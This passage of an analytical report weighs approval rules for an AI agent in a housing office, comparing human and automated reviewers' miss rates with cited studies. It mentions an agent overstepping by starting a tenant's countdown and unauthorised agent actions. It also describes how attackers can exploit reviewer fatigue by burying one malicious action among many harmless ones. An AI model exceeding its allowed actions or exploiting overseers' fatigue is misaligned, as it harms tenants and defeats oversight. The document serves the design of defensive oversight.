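| Harmful calls she catches | 0.3 | 0.34 | Calculation |
| Harmful calls that get past her | 5.7 | About 1.7 | Calculation |

The new policy lets through four fewer harmful calls a day, almost entirely because of permissions and staging. The officer catches roughly one every three days under either policy, but the new one saves her four hours.

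A weak point in this sum is its assumption that somebody will notice the two staged calls before they do lasting harm. If nobody does, about 3.7 harmful calls a day take effect. That is still fewer than 5.7, but the reduction is much smaller.

The 17% is also a poor estimate of what an officer would catch in three minutes with a tenant's account open. It comes from people answering ordinary prompts about commands, and the calculation doesn't account for her extra time or information. Rates in other settings are very different. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players missed about a third of the threats across 40,000 plays of an approval game. At that rate, an average of only 0.7 of the two remaining harmful calls would get past our officer. But the players were presumably looking for threats, which an officer with a pile of letters mostly isn't doing.

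#### Adding an automated reviewer

Suppose an automated reviewer checks the 20 proposals before the officer sees them. On average, about 0.2 of the two harmful calls would get through at the 89% detection rate of Anthropic's reviewer in the same experiment, and about 0.3 at its 17% miss rate on real overreaching actions. Both figures are far lower than the officer's 1.7, and the automated review takes none of her time.

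The estimate is much worse with the error rates from Ji and colleagues' deliberately ambiguous requests (70% of unauthorised actions missed, 32% of authorised ones blocked). Each day, the reviewer would on average let through 1.4 of the two harmful calls and block nearly six of the 18 harmless proposals.

Putting the officer after the automated reviewer may add less than it seems. If the two made unrelated mistakes, she would catch 17% of what the reviewer missed. But in Anthropic's experiment, the testers rejected only about 5% of the commands the reviewer missed, compared with nearly 14% of all commands. The commands the reviewer missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

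These rates may not transfer from coding to housing. Anthropic's planted commands were visibly dangerous, while the housing office's two bad letters look just like the 38 good ones. An officer looking at the accounts might still notice that something was wrong, so a person could be the better reviewer here. The office should replace these rates with its own once it has planted enough errors to measure them.

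### When more prompts make oversight worse

In the calculation, the officer catches about as much from 20 prompts as from 600. More prompts could make her catch less. Turan (2026) explores this possibility with a simulated reviewer in *Oversight Has a Capacity*.

Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them chosen to be hard to judge, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. A language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that scored above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest ran automatically.

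The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set capacity. After that, each review lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reaches the minimum at the 65th review.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
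|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When people review too few actions, dangerous ones run automatically, but when they review too many, they tire and approve dangerous actions among the safe ones. The safest policy in each case was somewhere in between.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With a capacity of 25 and a policy that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions gave the attacker a 40% chance of success. When the policy sent only 26% of routine actions, the attacker had no success until there were about 100 harmless ones. A stranger could try this on the housing office by sending many emails that each lead the agent to ask for approval.

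Turan acknowledges that all of this follows from assuming that reviewers tire in this way, and nobody fitted the curve to real people. It is also generous to assume that a fresh reviewer catches everything, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the start. Yan's experiment with real people found no benefit from cutting 18 prompts to ten, although two of Turan's three simulated reviewers could handle 18.

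The housing office shouldn't aim for 64% either. Two-thirds of Turan's test actions were dangerous, so a good policy had to send most of them to the reviewer. If only 1% of the agent's calls are harmful, the best share to send is likely to be much smaller. The head of housing can learn from the model that an unnecessary prompt has a downside, even when it takes the officer only a few seconds.

### The case for keeping the old rule

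The old rule, "AI drafts, you decide", is easy to teach because it fits in a sentence. Few people will memorise an eight-row table with five columns, so the table may protect tenants less than a cruder rule that they remember and follow.

Sorting by consequence doesn't end arguments about categories, either. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions three times, playing a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Overall agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The reviewers were simulated and the cases were deliberately hard, so real colleagues might agree more often. But clearer definitions won't settle the disagreement, because it was mostly about how much risk to tolerate.

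A table also needs upkeep. Huang and Zhou describe a tradeoff between categories so coarse that the system blocks safe actions and categories so fine that they become a burden to maintain. A subtler danger in an understaffed office is that each year, someone can make a reasonable case for moving one more action into the group that needs no approval. The old rule is harder to erode this way because it draws only one line, between drafting and deciding.

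For sensitive work, some organisations still successfully use the rule that AI may draft but not decide. In one of IMDA's case studies, an agent at Bank of Singapore drafts memos on where clients' wealth came from. It performs narrow tasks within a fixed workflow and can't start anything itself, and human reviewers make the decision. This is almost the original rule, except that the workflow enforces it.

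These are good arguments against giving the table to every officer. Most officers don't need it, because it is mainly for whoever sets up the agent's software. They could work from a shorter version: "If an action reaches a tenant or can't be undone, you release it yourself." That is about as easy to teach as the old rule, and it would have stopped the agent from starting the countdown.

The table is useful only if the office's software can enforce it. Many record systems can't let an agent add a note without also letting it change a tenant's status. An office with such a system should keep the old rule and give the agent read-only access, with a separate folder for its drafts. This is somewhat less convenient, but it again limits the agent to drafting.
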